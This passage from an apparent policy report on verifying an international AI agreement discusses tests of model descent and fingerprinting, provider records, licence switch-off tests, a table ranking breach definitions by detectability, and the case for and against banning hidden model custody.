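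Some methods also work poorly after particular changes to a model. In *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026), an older method that compares weights directly found almost no link between a Llama model and its pruned versions. In *Who Built This Model?* (2026), one measure gave a perfect score to a 7-billion-weight model at 4 bits and with 30 per cent of its weights pruned, while some others gave the 4-bit copy less than 0.4. The parties should therefore agree on several tests in advance, so that nobody can pick the one that gives a convenient answer.

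Inspectors who can only query a suspect model can look for a fingerprint, a hidden pattern in the model's answers that its developer planted before release. The fingerprint in *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* (2025) takes about 1,000 queries to read and survived quantization, fine-tuning and the removal of half the weights. *From Bits to Beliefs* (2026) describes a planted code that was tested on three models, whose 4-bit copies still reproduced 97 to 100 per cent of its bits. Neither method helps with models like R1 that are already in circulation without a fingerprint.

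*TokenPrint* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026) describes a test that requires access to a model's internal results but no planted signal. It compares the words those results favour when models are asked 250 factual questions. 8-bit copies scored 0.92 for similarity to their originals, and 4-bit copies scored 0.82 to 0.85. The closest pair of different models scored 0.81, so a threshold that caught every 4-bit copy would leave almost no margin against false matches. Models trained separately on the same data scored 0.48, higher than the 0.39 for fine-tuned versions of a common base, so the method partly measures shared training data.

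### Customers, keys and contracts

Under the access definition, most of the evidence is in the provider's records, which include the account holder's name, payment details and network address, and the time and content of each request. These records would be enough to show that a barred ministry had bought access under its own name. Hashing the traffic, as Cankaya and colleagues propose, would help inspectors check whether the provider had left requests out of the records.

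Resellers and false identities, both allegedly used in the distillation campaigns against American developers, hide who is using an account. The provider sees the reseller's account and payment, but only the reseller knows who the customer is. Even if the provider notices that a group of accounts behave alike, it may not learn who is behind them. Providers also delete records. AWS keeps traffic to some Claude models for at most 30 days, so an inspector who arrived six weeks after the requests were made would find none of them.

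Licences, contracts and records of who holds which key are evidence of who controls a model. Inspectors can also test claims about control. For example, if a ministry says its sealed server needs the developer's monthly licence to run the model, the developer can withhold the licence while inspectors watch. The claim is false if the model keeps running. If the model stops, the claim is true of that server, but the ministry might have another copy elsewhere.

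### Which breaches are easiest to show

The table ranks the definitions by how likely inspectors are to find a breach and show that it happened.

| Rank | Definition | Breach by a large company at known sites | Breach that a government hides | Proof once inspectors find it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operation | Power, traffic and re-run answers | Possible to find at about 10,000 chips, very hard at 16 | Good while the model is running |
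| 2 | Access | Provider's records | Hard if it uses resellers or a provider outside the agreement | Good for the account, weak for the person behind it |
| 3 | Control | Contracts, keys and a switch-off test | Hard if the key or agreement is secret | Depends on documents and witnesses |
| 4 | Custody | Declared files, logs and data limits | Almost impossible without an informant | Very good, from a hash or a test of descent |

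Operation ranks first because a large service is hard to hide, but its advantage over custody nearly disappears for a model running on two servers. Custody would rank first on proof alone, because a matching file is stronger evidence than a contract or an account name.

### Whether to ban what nobody can verify

Critics object that an unverifiable ban on holding models would be worse than none, because honest governments would delete their copies while dishonest ones would keep theirs and gain an advantage. Baker and colleagues write that states may refuse to limit their own AI for this reason, and that one-sided compliance would do little to reduce some risks. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which has no inspections, is a discouraging precedent, because the Soviet Union joined it and then secretly expanded a huge biological weapons programme.

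Defenders of such a ban reply that it would still bind firms, leaving thieves fewer places to steal a model from. Prosecutors could act whenever a copy turned up, such as in a raid or after a leak, and the tests of descent would give them good evidence. A ban also gives insiders a violation to report. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed an institute in the Soviet biological weapons programme, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the work. Because the Biological Weapons Convention banned that work, Western governments could confront Moscow about breaking the treaty.

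MIRI's draft would encourage whistleblowers with secure reporting channels, protection from retaliation, and asylum for them and their families. A credible report could lead to a challenge inspection, for which the host country would have to open the site within 24 hours, though that is long enough to wipe a drive. The agreement's Executive Council would also have to approve each inspection by consensus. Its first members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own sites.

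Baker and colleagues caution that the value of whistleblowers depends on the number and loyalty of accomplices. Suppose that each person who knows of a breach has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year. The chance that at least one person reports it that year is 63 per cent if 100 people know and 5 per cent if five know. Running a national AI service takes hundreds of people, while keeping a drive in a safe takes a handful. Whistleblowers therefore help least with detecting a hidden drive, which is already the hardest breach to find.

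Scher and Thiergart argue that imperfect checks should still be used, since several of them can work well together. How far that holds for a custody ban depends on what someone could do with a hidden copy. The ban's defenders have the better case if a model is dangerous only when thousands of chips run it, because a cheat would gain little before doing something that inspectors can detect. But if a small team with 16 chips could use the model to gain a decisive military advantage, the critics have the better case, because no government would rely on a rival's promise to delete it. Rivals would then have to guard the weights jointly from the first day of training or stop anyone from training the model at all.
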